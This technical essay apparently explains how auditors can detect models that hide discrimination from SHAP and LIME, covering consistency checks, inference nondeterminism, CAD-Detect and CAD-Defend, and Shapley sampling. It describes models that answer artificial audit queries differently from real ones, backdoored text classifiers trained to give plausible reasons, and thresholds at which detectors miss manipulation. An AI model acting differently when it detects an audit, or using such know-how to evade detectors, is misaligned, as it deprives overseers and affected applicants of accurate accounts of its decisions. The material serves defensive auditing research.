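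P(pair) = P(approval in the advantaged group) × (1 − α)

If the advantaged group's approval rate is 50% and α is 0.8, one pair in ten is incoherent, and 44 pairs give 99% confidence. If the approval rate is 10%, as it might be for a competitive job, most pairs consist of two refusals, so only one in fifty is incoherent and the auditor needs 228 pairs for the same confidence.

### Score changes that cross no cut-off

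A pair is incoherent only if its two decisions differ, so a difference in score alone doesn't count. In the linear model from earlier, f = 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1p, changing p moves every score by 0.1, but with a cut-off of 0.5 only a affects the decision. None of the four possible pairs is incoherent, so even a complete search finds no sign that the model uses p. With a cut-off of 0.95, one pair is incoherent, because a person with a and b scores 1.0 with p and 0.9 without it.

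The four-applicant model also passes a check on decisions with a cut-off of 0.7, but the swap between A and B would matter if the employer later used the list to fill a single place.

An auditor who can see scores should therefore compare them. If a noiseless model shifts the score of every member of one group by 0.02, a single pair is enough to detect the shift. If the auditor sees only decisions, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the same shift changes about 2% of decisions, and the auditor needs 228 pairs for a 99% chance of finding one. A provider that withholds its scores makes this check require more than 200 times as many pairs, without changing any of the model's answers.

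### Rankings that depend on the list

These checks all assume that the answers should agree, which need not hold for a ranking model. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) notes that language-model rankers do well partly because they score all candidates together and can take the whole list into account. A shopping site might lower the score of a fifth pair of black boots because the list already has four.

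A provider with such a model should be able to state how the list affects the scores, and the auditor can then test that rule instead. Suppose the provider of the four-applicant model says the model divides each score by the highest in the list. Every applicant sent alone would then get 1.0, and the alone-versus-list check would fail for nearly everyone even though nothing was wrong. But dividing all the scores by the same number can't change their order, so if B overtakes A when C and D join the list, the stated rule is false. If the provider says only that scores may depend on context, the auditor can't test the claim, because no result could contradict it.

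The order of the records is harder to justify as an influence, since a set of applicants has no natural order, but it matters a good deal in practice. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, had three language models rank lists of films and books, with each list presented in 20 different orders. They read the rankings from the models' probabilities, so the same list in the same order always produced the same result. For lists of 25 items, the rankings from two orders of the same list had an average Kendall's τ between 0.58 and 0.70, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. About 45 to 63 of the 300 pairs of items therefore switched places when only the input order changed.

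This experiment involved no attempt to deceive, so an auditor can infer little about a provider's intentions from a failed reordering check. The available repairs are incomplete or computationally demanding. The most consistent method that Bito and colleagues tested picks the best item, removes it, reshuffles the rest and starts again. It takes 25 runs of the model for 25 items and still reaches an agreement of only 0.76 to 0.83. Another method largely evened out the advantage of particular positions on average, in the setting where they measured this, but had the least consistent rankings, with agreement below 0.13. An auditor who checked only whether each position had the same average chance of reaching the top five would have preferred it to the unmodified model. *One Pass, Any Order* proposes a design in which the order can't affect the scores, so a provider that uses such a design would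 find it hard to excuse a failed reordering check.

For other rankers, the auditor can avoid the problem by keeping the list and its order fixed and changing only one person's protected feature. Some of the change in scores may still be due to wording alone. For comparison, the auditor can change something that shouldn't matter, such as an application number, and see how far the scores move. The protected feature is suspect if changing it moves the scores further, or more often in one direction.

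### Language models and their neighbours on the server

Language models can also fail these checks without any manipulation, because even a single query repeated at temperature 0 can get different responses. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to a large open model 1,000 times and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), but at the next token, 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight gave it as New York City.

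The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In the lab's example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. To an auditor, this looks as if a record's score depends on the other records in the batch, although the server never mixes the contents of the requests.

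The effect can be as large as the differences in the four-applicant example. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four language models on different numbers and types of processors and with different batch sizes. In one case the probability of the leading token fell from 49.75% to 46.64%, which put another token ahead. If a lender used that probability as a credit score, the score would shift by 0.03, more than the 0.02 difference between applicants A and B. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation.

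Large shifts are rare, but they occur where they can do most harm. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) repeated the same requests 50 times while varying the other requests in the batch. Roughly 90% of the token probabilities it tracked moved by less than 0.01 percentage points, and only about 1% moved by as much as 5. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between about 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, because the formula that turns a model's internal values into probabilities is steepest in the middle. A change of 0.1 in the internal value moves a probability of 0.5 by about 0.025, but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.001. Cut-offs usually lie in the middle range, so applicants close to a cut-off also get the noisiest scores.

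*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the shape of the batch also changed a model's decisions, leading it to issue a different instruction to outside software for 2 of 188 requests. That is about 1%, the same as the share of altered answers that 459 probes are meant to detect. At that rate, an auditor who sent 459 probes to an honest provider would expect about five differences.

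This excuse applies only to some models, and it is getting weaker. A conventional credit model that adds up a few dozen terms at ordinary precision has rounding errors far smaller than 0.02. For language models, Thinking Machines Lab obtained 1,000 identical responses after rewriting the relevant calculations, although in a separate speed test its improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), 50 trials of the same prompt on software for running language models produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. Qi and colleagues fix the shape of the batch for selected requests, which made the outputs of those requests identical regardless of what else was in the batch. In one of their set-ups, this slowed processing by less than 1% compared with ordinary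 batching.

An auditor can reasonably ask for such a mode, but preferably one that every customer gets. To switch it on only for the auditor, the provider has to know which requests are the auditor's.

Where no such mode exists, the direction of the changes helps to separate rounding from interference, because rounding errors should not favour one group. Suppose the scores of 16 out of 20 members of group 1 fall when the auditor submits their records in a list instead of one at a time. If rounding were equally likely to raise or lower each score, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 1.2%. The auditor should use records of similar length for each group, since length affects how the server arranges a batch.

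### Models that change, and providers that remember

A model that keeps learning from new data may answer the same query differently over time because the model itself has changed. Commercial services also change in less obvious ways. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and provides a "fingerprint" with its answers so that users can track changes to the system. The fingerprint has limited value in an audit because it comes from the provider.

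The auditor can control for gradual change by sending a record alone, then in the list, then alone again. If the first and third answers match and the second differs, an update is an unlikely explanation, because the model would have had to change and then change back. If the auditor sent all the single records one week and the lists the next, they could not tell whether a difference came from an update or from sending the records in a list.

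Sending the queries close together makes it easier for the provider to recognise them. A provider that stores its answers can return the same one whenever a record is repeated, so agreement between repeats may show only that the provider reused a stored answer. It may also recognise the second half of a pair. An auditor can make this harder by sending the halves from different accounts, in a random order and some days apart, but the longer the interval, the more likely it is that the model has changed for legitimate reasons. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users pool their observations, and mention researchers who studied Uber's surge pricing with 43 accounts. Real customers' records would also look like ordinary queries, but people would have to share sensitive information such as their savings.

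Providers can also limit queries, often for ordinary security reasons. At 100 queries a day, 459 pairs take just over nine days and 4,603 pairs take about three months. If each of the 459 records needs 16 repeats in both conditions, the audit takes 147 days, and the provider may replace the model before it ends.

### Checking an explanation against its input

When a language model explains its own decision, an auditor can also check whether the explanation fits the input and the label. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested this on text classifiers with a backdoor, in which a hidden trigger in the text forces the model to give a particular label. Their method asks the model for a label and a short reason, measures how much of the reason's wording comes from the input, and flags texts for which the overlap is unusually low compared with 256 clean examples. It needs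 one query per text. Across two models, five datasets and four kinds of backdoor, it usually missed less than 2% of triggered texts and wrongly flagged at most 3.7% of clean ones, although it missed half of the triggered texts in one combination. It did much worse when Liu and Zou also trained the backdoored model to give plausible reasons, which they tried on one dataset. It then missed between 69% and 92% of triggered texts with the false-alarm rate set at 10%. A more elaborate version, which asks the model to quote its evidence and then classifies the quotations separately, missed between 46% and 63%. Both versions rely on answers from the suspect model, so they work best against an attacker who hasn't prepared for them.

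## Can an auditor tell when a model answers artificial queries differently?

A model can apply one rule to real people and another to artificial queries, even if it returns the same answer every time an auditor repeats a query. SHAP and LIME then describe the rule for artificial queries, not the one applied to customers. Real and artificial records are often easy to tell apart. *SHLIME* (2025), which proposes combining SHAP and LIME, plots real US defendants' records alongside LIME's altered versions, and the two form clearly separate groups.

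An auditor's simplest test is to send real and artificial records separately and compare the answers. Senevirathna, Siniarski and colleagues, in *Deceiving Post-hoc Explainable AI (XAI) Methods in Network Intrusion Detection* (2024), tried this on software that detects break-ins to computer networks. They measured the statistical distance between a model's answers to real records and its answers to altered ones. This identified a manipulated model with high confidence, but they left the choice of threshold to future work. Setting one is hard because an honest model may also answer the two sets differently. If 50% of real applicants earn enough for a loan and only 30% of artificial ones do, an honest model approves 50% of the real applicants and 30% of the artificial ones.

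Carmichael and Scheirer avoid this problem by asking whether each answer is unusual for the record that received it. The technique is called conditional anomaly detection, and *Adaptive graph-based algorithms for conditional anomaly detection and semi-supervised learning* (2026) traces it to 2007 work on medical records. Loan refusals and high incomes are both common, but refusing an applicant with a high income and no debts is unusual if the lender has approved all similar applicants.

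### How KNN-CAD scores an answer

Carmichael and Scheirer's detector, KNN-CAD, compares the model's answer to a query with its answers to similar real records. The auditor first collects realistic reference records and sends them to the model. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct outcomes. KNN-CAD then works as follows:

1. Put all features on a common scale and find the reference records closest to the query. The experiments used the 15 nearest.
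2. Separate the neighbours that received the same answer as the query from those that received the other answer.
3. Reduce each group to a single distance, such as the median, mean or maximum.
4. Calculate the score from the two distances:

score = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

If the model approves an artificial applicant whose approved neighbours are at a distance of 0.5 and whose refused neighbours are at 1.5, the approval scores 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.75. A refusal would have scored 0.25. When a group is empty, KNN-CAD treats its distance as infinite, so an answer scores 1 if all the neighbours share it and 0 if none do.

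Carmichael and Scheirer derive the formula by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two distances and converting it to a probability with the logistic function. But the result is only a ratio of distances, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that the model approves 75% of such applicants.

The score depends heavily on the summary chosen in step 3. The main experiments used the maximum, so an answer scores above 0.5 only if all 15 neighbours share it or the most distant neighbour has the other answer. If 14 neighbours have the same answer as the query and the furthest of them is at 1.5, one neighbour with the other answer at 0.5 lowers the score to 0.25. The minimum compares the nearest neighbour with each answer. It separated honest from manipulated models best when Carmichael and Scheirer varied the settings on one dataset, although it began to fail for SHAP in one configuration with more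 than 50 neighbours.

An auditor can also replace KNN-CAD, because the procedures built on it accept any conditional anomaly detector. *Flow-CAD* (2026) compares newer detectors on tabular datasets such as body fat and concrete measurements. The new detector had the best average rank, 1.9, just ahead of the existing QCAD at 2.3, though QCAD did better on some individual datasets. Good results on this kind of data don't establish that a detector would catch a dishonest lender.

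A single low score is weak evidence of manipulation. Even with an honest model, applicants near the cut-off have both approved and refused neighbours, so an approval or a refusal may score low. The auditor therefore has to compare many scores.

### Comparing real and artificial queries

To make this comparison with CAD-Detect, the auditor fits KNN-CAD to most of the reference records (90% in the experiments) and sets the rest aside. SHAP or LIME then generates artificial queries around the records set aside, and KNN-CAD scores the model's answers to the real records and the artificial queries. For each set, CAD-Detect plots the share of scores at or below each value and measures the area under the curve. The detection statistic is the area for artificial queries minus the area for real records. CAD-Detect flags the model if this statistic reaches a chosen threshold.

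For scores between 0 and 1, the area under each curve is 1 minus the average score, so the statistic, which is the difference between the areas, equals the average score for real records minus the average score for artificial queries. If scores average 0.90 for real records and 0.70 for artificial queries, the statistic is 0.20.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested CAD-Detect on the German Credit, COMPAS, and Communities and Crime datasets. COMPAS contains records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the model predicts whether they will reoffend. Communities and Crime combines census and police data to predict violent crime rates in US communities. Each model followed a rule based on one protected feature, such as classifying a defendant as high-risk if they were African American. The honest version discriminated openly by applying this rule to every query. The manipulated version switched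 to a harmless rule for queries that it classified as artificial. For two of the datasets, there were two manipulated versions of the model.

| Method and dataset | Statistic, honest model | Statistic, manipulated models |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, COMPAS | −0.02 | 0.20 and 0.25 |
| SHAP, German Credit | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| SHAP, Communities and Crime | 0.00 | 0.13 and 0.12 |
| LIME, COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 and 0.30 |
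| LIME, German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| LIME, Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 and 0.12 |

These are averages over 10 trials, with standard deviations of at most 0.02. For SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 separates the honest models from the manipulated ones. A threshold of 0.06 is about six standard deviations from the nearest result on either side.

For LIME, the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, a gap no wider than one standard deviation of the results on either side. If repeated results follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 0.115 would wrongly flag the honest COMPAS model in about 31% of trials and miss each manipulated Communities and Crime model equally often. This is a rough estimate because the published figures are rounded, but it makes Carmichael and Scheirer's description of the results as "without false positives" seem too strong for LIME.

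They also derived the usable thresholds from the same results they were meant to separate. Each explanation method had only three honest models, and repeating each trial ten times doesn't increase that number. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, zero false alarms among three honest models would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 63% at the 95% confidence level.

LIME's queries are harder to judge because they are less realistic. If an artificial applicant resembles nobody in the reference data, even an honest model may treat the applicant differently from the nearest neighbours. Unrealistic queries are also the easiest for a provider to recognise. In the experiments, the manipulated models classified 99% of records correctly as real or artificial when the auditor used LIME, compared with 71% to 85% for SHAP (both figures average the accuracy on the two kinds of record).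 More realistic queries should therefore be easier for the auditor to judge and harder for the provider to recognise. Some explanation methods, covered in a later section, generate such queries directly.

With SHAP, the mistakes also hurt the provider. On German Credit, the manipulated model's decisions on real clients matched its biased rule only 83% of the time. About one client in six therefore got a decision the provider didn't intend, which a bank might not accept.

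The right threshold also seems to depend on the dataset. On Communities and Crime, LIME's statistic was 0.09 for the honest model and 0.12 for the manipulated ones, a difference of about three standard deviations. An auditor who knew the honest value for that dataset could tell them apart fairly well. The auditor could estimate that value by training a copy of the model on the provider's answers to realistic records and running CAD-Detect on the copy, which has no second rule to switch to. But the copy may respond to unrealistic records differently from the original, so the estimate would be approximate.

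### A later rerun

Kumar and Kasyap (2026), in *Crushing the Evidence*, ran CAD-Detect on the same three datasets and a fourth about payment fraud. They used neural networks instead of one-feature rules and set the threshold at about 0.11. CAD-Detect flagged all four models that switched rules on artificial queries, with statistics between 0.19 and 0.22. It missed all four models that concealed a feature's influence without switching, with statistics of at most 0.01.

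CAD-Detect misses these cases because it tests for a difference between two sets of answers. A model that applies one rule to everything produces no such difference, even if the explanation of that rule is misleading. A low statistic therefore doesn't show that the explanation is accurate.

Kumar and Kasyap give no CAD-Detect results for ordinary models. The closest comparison is with four models that contained a hidden trigger but did nothing to mislead an explanation method. CAD-Detect gave these models statistics between 0.003 and 0.026 and flagged none of them, which is mildly reassuring about false alarms.

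A flag doesn't prove discrimination either. Carmichael and Scheirer note that a company may conceal its model's behaviour to protect privacy or to stop competitors from copying the model. A lender's system might also reject impossible records, such as a 19-year-old with 35 years of service, and an auditor might mistake this for manipulation. The auditor can ask the provider to state such rules in advance and leave out the queries those rules cover.

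### Explaining the model after removing suspicious answers

When an auditor suspects that a model has a second rule, CAD-Defend helps explain the first by filtering the artificial queries before SHAP or LIME uses them. KNN-CAD scores the model's answer to each query, CAD-Defend discards queries that score below a threshold, and SHAP or LIME generates replacements until there are enough. *Conditional anomaly detection with soft harmonic functions* (2026) notes that conditional anomaly detection normally ranks cases by how anomalous they are, while methods for finding mislabelled examples remove them. CAD-Defend uses the ranking to decide which queries to remove.

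To measure how well this works, Carmichael and Scheirer calculated the rank correlation between the features the model used and their importance in the explanation. A higher correlation is better, but even a perfect explanation scores well below 1 because the true ranking puts one feature at the top and ties all the others. The honest results are therefore the natural baseline.

| Method and dataset | Honest | Honest, with CAD-Defend | Manipulated | Manipulated, with CAD-Defend |
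|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, COMPAS | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.23 and 0.10 | 0.30 and 0.31 |
| LIME, German Credit | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| LIME, Communities and Crime | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 and 0.17 | 0.20 and 0.31 |
| SHAP, COMPAS | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 and 0.24 | 0.28 and 0.26 |
| SHAP, German Credit | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| SHAP, Communities and Crime | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.07 and 0.07 | 0.19 and 0.30 |

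CAD-Defend improved the explanation of the manipulated model in all ten cases, usually to about the honest level. On COMPAS, race returned to the top of the explanations. The repair fell short only for one of the manipulated Communities and Crime models explained with LIME, where the protected feature appeared more often in second place but did not return to first. CAD-Detect's statistic for that model was 0.12, at the edge of the usable range, so the auditor would also have had the weakest warning there.

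The table also shows that CAD-Defend affects honest models. On Communities and Crime, it raised SHAP's correlation for the honest model from 0.08 to 0.20 and lowered LIME's from 0.21 to 0.16. Carmichael and Scheirer also report the mean squared difference between the defended attributions and those of the honest model, which was 0.00 for most models. But a reported 0.00 could be as high as 0.005 before rounding, or a typical difference of about 0.07 per feature. This is larger than any score change in the four-applicant example, so a reported 0.00 doesn't show whether CAD-Defend recovers small attributions accurately.

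The filter may be least reliable for the closest decisions. CAD-Defend's listed threshold in the experiments is 0.75. An answer reaches it only if no neighbours have the other answer, or if those that do are at least three times as far away as those with the same answer. The 15 nearest neighbours are often at similar distances, so CAD-Defend probably keeps mainly the queries whose neighbours all agree. For applicants near an honest model's cut-off, neighbours often disagree, so CAD-Defend could discard many legitimate answers and base the explanation on people whose outcomes were clear.

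### Reference records and query limits

Carmichael and Scheirer's auditor needs realistic records, which they acknowledge can be expensive or difficult to collect. The number required seems manageable, since KNN-CAD performed almost as well on COMPAS with 10% of the available data as with all of it. But the reference records came from the same dataset as the provider's training records, which is about the closest match an auditor could get. If an auditor's records differ too much from the training records, the provider's model may classify them as artificial too. It would then apply its harmless rule to both the realistic and the artificial records, and the statistic would stay near zero.

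KNN-CAD compares the model's answers only with each other, so it can't expose a provider that lies consistently. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, prove that some false answers are undetectable without outside knowledge. In their example, someone who has never learned what cats and dogs are can't catch a system that always swaps the two labels. With enough labelled examples from the subject area, their detectors identified altered explanations of text classifiers with more than 80% accuracy.

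Outside knowledge works best if the provider doesn't have it too. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, study an auditor who compares a provider's answers with a labelled dataset. They prove that a provider who knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can always give answers that look both fair and honest, if such answers exist. An auditor should therefore keep the dataset private for as long as possible, although the provider sees each record when the auditor submits it.

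Detecting manipulation takes fewer queries than explaining decisions, so it makes sense to run CAD-Detect first. On COMPAS, CAD-Detect's results stabilised at about 1,000 artificial queries, while explaining every test record took millions. An auditor with 500 reference records and 1,000 artificial queries needs 1,500 queries, which takes 15 days at 100 queries a day. Explaining one person's result with LIME's setting of 5,000 altered versions takes 50 days at the same rate. If CAD-Defend discards half of the queries, the explanation takes 100 days, because the model has to answer each query before KNN-CAD can score it.

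Sending many similar queries in a row may reveal the audit. Carmichael and Scheirer suggest mixing the queries so that consecutive ones concern different people, and sending them slowly enough to avoid suspicion. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) uses cryptography to hide which records on a larger list belong to the audit. The provider still sees the whole list, though, so it could spot artificial records even without knowing which ones the auditor chose.

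### Irregular manipulation

Carmichael and Scheirer tested manipulated models designed to answer every artificial query differently. They did not test a provider that does this irregularly, and they cite Schneider and colleagues' work as evidence that infrequent manipulation can be hard to detect.

A model that answers only some artificial queries differently would be harder to detect. The statistic is a difference between averages, so it shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of artificial queries answered differently. For SHAP on COMPAS, it was −0.02 when the model answered none of them differently and 0.20 for one of the manipulated models. If that manipulated model had answered only a random tenth of the artificial queries differently, the statistic would have been about 0.00, far below a threshold of 0.06.

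The provider would also conceal less. SHAP averages the model's answers, so changing a random tenth of them removes only about a tenth of the protected feature's attribution. It is more serious if the model changes its answers to every query about a few people and to none about the rest. The explanations for those few people would be as misleading as before, but the overall statistic would hardly change. An auditor should therefore calculate the statistic for each person as well as for the whole sample, and repeat the calculation with new queries for anyone whose result stands out, since some results will stand out by chance.

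### Differences inside a bin

KNN-CAD compares labels, so it needs answers that fall into classes. If a model returns a numerical score, Carmichael and Scheirer first sort the scores into bins and treat each bin as a class, which discards any difference between scores in the same bin.

Suppose the provider's model gives the four applicants their first set of scores when it classifies their records as real and their second set when it classifies the same records as artificial. Between the two sets, A and B swap scores of 0.90 and 0.88, and C and D swap 0.60 and 0.55. Whether the auditor sees a change depends on the bin edges. In the table, a score exactly on an edge belongs to the higher bin.

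| Bin width | Edges | Applicants who change bin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | none |
| 0.10 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and so on | all four |
| 0.10 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on | none |

Moving the edges by 0.05 makes every change disappear. If the edges are placed at random relative to the scores, the chance that a shift crosses an edge is the size of the shift divided by the bin width, up to a maximum of 1. With bins 0.1 wide, this chance is 20% for A and B and 50% for C and D.

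An auditor may not notice a different answer for A even if it crosses a bin edge. A's closest neighbours probably also have scores around 0.9, some just above the edge and some just below, so either bin would be a plausible answer for A.

Narrower bins would catch more of the changes, but they would also make honest answers look suspicious. With bins 0.01 wide, few of an applicant's 15 neighbours would fall in the same bin as the applicant, even if the model followed one rule throughout. KNN-CAD also ignores the order of the bins, so a score of 0.89 counts as equally different from its neighbours whether they scored 0.91 or 0.11.

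A detector that works with numerical scores would not need the bins. The auditor could take each record's score, subtract the average score of its neighbours, and compare these differences between real and artificial queries. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting an average shift of 0.02 takes 392 queries of each kind, by the formula from the previous section. Shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in the average, so for the four applicants the auditor would again need a separate average for each group.

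## Does computing Shapley values from fewer coalitions help?

An effect that cancels out over all coalitions might still show up in some of them. That seems to be the idea behind Yuan and Dasgupta's suggestion to compute SHAP from incomplete coalitions, which could mean three different things:

- a random sample of coalitions
- only very small or very large coalitions
- only coalitions that fit a grouping of the features, for example one that keeps income and savings together.

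SHAP software already uses all of these methods to save queries. The studies discussed below measure the methods' accuracy only on unmanipulated models, so the case for or against using them as a defence relies on arithmetic rather than direct tests.

### How the software chooses coalitions

Kernel SHAP's default budget is 2,048 coalitions plus two for each feature, according to SHAP's documentation. A model with 11 features has exactly 2,048 coalitions, so the default covers them all. With 20 features, it covers 2,088 of 1,048,576, or 0.2%. An auditor who uses the default settings on a model with 12 or more features is therefore using only some of the coalitions. Each coalition takes one query per background record, so with 100 records, a single explanation of the 20-feature model takes 208,800 queries, or more than five years at 100 queries a day.

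Kernel SHAP draws each coalition with a probability proportional to its weight in the regression. With 20 features, about 30% of the draws contain one feature or 19. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) explains that the SHAP library improves on this by taking every coalition of a given size when the budget allows. A budget of 2,088 coalitions covers all 420 with 1, 2, 18 or 19 features, but not the 2,280 with 3 or 17, so the library samples from those with 3 to 17 features.

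Musco and Witter's alternative, Leverage SHAP, picks a coalition size uniformly at random, then picks a random coalition of that size. This matches the Shapley formula, which gives each size the same total weight. They measured the relative squared error, which is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared attributions. On a census income dataset, with ten coalitions per feature, the median error was 0.0010 for Leverage SHAP and 0.0049 for the SHAP library.

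Both methods also use paired sampling, which Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proposed. Whenever the software draws a coalition S, it also evaluates the complement S′, which contains all the features that S leaves out. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this helps. Shapley values depend only on the "odd" part of the coalition values,

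v_odd(S) = [v(S) − v(S′)] / 2

and each pair supplies one such value directly. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that paired sampling gives exact attributions if no more than two features interact at a time, once the sample contains enough different coalitions.

Permutation sampling takes a different approach. It draws random orders in which the features join and averages each feature's marginal contributions.

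A default setting in SHAP may matter more to an auditor than the choice among these methods. Since version 0.47, SHAP's Kernel SHAP function has selected ten features by default and left the others out of the explanation. A protected feature ranked eleventh gets an attribution of zero, even if its true Shapley value is 0.02. The auditor should switch this selection off.

### Error and the number of coalitions

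In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) compare several estimators on a model trained on a 20-feature version of the German Credit data. OddSHAP, from Fumagalli and colleagues, models only the odd part of the coalition values, including the strongest interactions. ShapleyOG, the paper's new method, uses the results so far to choose which coalitions to evaluate next. The table gives the geometric mean of the relative squared error over 30 explained records, in thousandths.

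| Coalitions | Permutation | Kernel SHAP, unpaired | Leverage SHAP | OddSHAP | ShapleyOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 23 | 18 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 512 | 11 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 2,048 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 4,096 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

To convert these figures into units of score, suppose the squares of one client's 20 attributions add up to 0.09. Kernel SHAP's relative error of 0.0015 at 2,048 coalitions then means a typical error of √(0.09 × 0.0015 / 20), or about 0.003, per feature. At 256 coalitions, the typical error is 0.009 for Kernel SHAP and 0.003 for ShapleyOG. These errors are all small enough for an auditor to notice an honest attribution of 0.02, so a good estimator can save many queries.

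These experiments were easier than most audits in one respect, because the model accepts records with missing values. Each coalition therefore took one query, and its value was exact. When an audit uses background data instead, each coalition's value is an average over background records, and using fewer of them makes it noisier. Musco and Witter found that Leverage SHAP matched or beat the other estimators when this kind of noise was low or moderate.

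### Why leaving out coalitions isn't enough

As explained earlier, group membership has a marginal contribution of zero in every coalition if the provider's model uses it only to reassign a fixed set of scores. Any weighted sum of some or all of these contributions is therefore also zero. Permutation sampling, using only small or large coalitions, and grouping therefore cannot detect this use of group membership.

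Kernel SHAP fits a regression to the coalition values instead of adding up marginal contributions. The manipulated model has the same coalition values as an honest model that ignores the group, so Kernel SHAP returns the same attributions for both if it uses the same coalitions and background records. The group's attribution may not be exactly zero, because a regression on a sample of coalitions makes errors, but the errors are the same for both models. An auditor therefore cannot use them to tell the manipulated model from the honest one.

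Leaving out coalitions can reveal effects that cancel out when all of them are averaged. For example, a model might compute f = 0.04p − 0.08ap for a person with a = p = 1, with missing features counted as 0. The protected feature p adds 0.04 when it joins first and subtracts 0.04 when it joins after a, so its attribution is zero. An auditor who used only the empty coalition would get 0.04, but an auditor who has computed both marginal contributions can see the effect by looking at each one. Honest models also contain interactions like this, so finding one is little evidence of the provider's intentions.

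### Averaging over different records

The auditor has to average over different people to detect scores that cancel out between them. Suppose the four applicants in the example are the background data, and they get the first set of scores before group membership is added to a coalition and the second set afterwards. The table shows what happens if the software averages only two of the four scores.

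| Records averaged | Before | After | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.7325 | 0.7325 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.890 | 0.890 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.750 | 0.715 | −0.035 |
| A and D | 0.725 | 0.740 | +0.015 |
| B and C | 0.740 | 0.725 | −0.015 |
| B and D | 0.715 | 0.750 | +0.035 |
| C and D | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0 |

Four of the six pairs reveal an effect, but the six results average zero, so an auditor who repeats the calculation with many pairs has to look at the spread of the results, not their mean. The effect also shrinks as the subset grows. If half of 100 background records gain 0.02 and the other half lose 0.02, the average change in a random 25 of them is typically about 0.0035.

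The comparison works best if the software uses the same records before and after. If the model is deterministic, changing a feature it ignores then has no effect on any score, so even a difference of 0.0035 is informative. If the software draws new records for each coalition, it might compare records A and B before with C and D after, and find a drop of 0.315 unrelated to the group. With 25 new records on each side and a standard deviation of 0.2 among the scores, ordinary variation is about 0.057, sixteen times the 0.0035 effect.

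A model that balances the scores within each list can also do so when the software sends a list containing only A and C. The auditor therefore has to send all four records and average only some of the answers. But with all four answers, the auditor can compare them one by one, as in the consistency checks, and see the changes of 0.02 and 0.05 directly.

### Calibrating with an irrelevant input

When an estimate contains sampling error, the auditor needs to know how large an attribution an irrelevant feature would get by chance. Mayer and Wüthrich give an example with five inputs and attributions between about −1.1 and 0.8. The first input's exact attribution is −0.815, but Kernel SHAP with 100 random pairs of coalitions returned −0.859. This error occurs even though five inputs have only 32 coalitions, because the method draws them with replacement and the sample doesn't reproduce the correct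 weights.

An auditor can create an irrelevant input without the provider's help. The auditor copies the column for sex, shuffles its values among the records, and has the explanation software treat the result as an extra feature. A small program removes this column before each query, so the provider never sees it. The column's true attribution is zero, so any attribution the software reports for it is estimation error.

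The auditor then computes attributions for the same person 20 times, with a fresh sample of coalitions each time, and counts how often sex gets a larger absolute attribution than the dummy. If neither feature has any effect, sex should get the larger one in about half the runs, and the chance of this happening in 15 or more is about 2%. If the software also draws fresh background records for each run, the comparison accounts for the noise they add.

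A positive result means that the estimate varies with sex more than chance would explain, but it doesn't distinguish manipulation from open use of the feature. A negative result doesn't show that the model ignores sex, because a protected feature whose effects cancel out in every coalition's average behaves exactly like the dummy.

Permutation sampling makes this calibration unnecessary in one case. If the model is deterministic and the software uses the same background records throughout, every marginal contribution of an irrelevant feature is zero, so its estimate is zero however few orders the software draws. Kernel SHAP doesn't guarantee this. But permutation sampling needs more queries for each draw. Mayer and Wüthrich count about two coalition values per feature for an order and its reverse, compared with two in total for a pair of coalitions in Kernel SHAP. An auditor interested in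 a single protected feature might accept larger errors for other features to get an exact zero when that feature is irrelevant.

### What small coalitions miss

Using only small coalitions can give an attribution of zero to a feature that the model openly uses. For example, suppose the model is f = a × b × p, where each input is 1 for the explained person and 0 in the baseline, so the score is 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise. The protected feature p adds nothing to the empty coalition, to a alone or to b alone. It adds 1 to the coalition of a and b, which has a weight of 1/3, so the exact attribution of p is 1/3. If the auditor considers only coalitions with at most one other feature, p gets 0.

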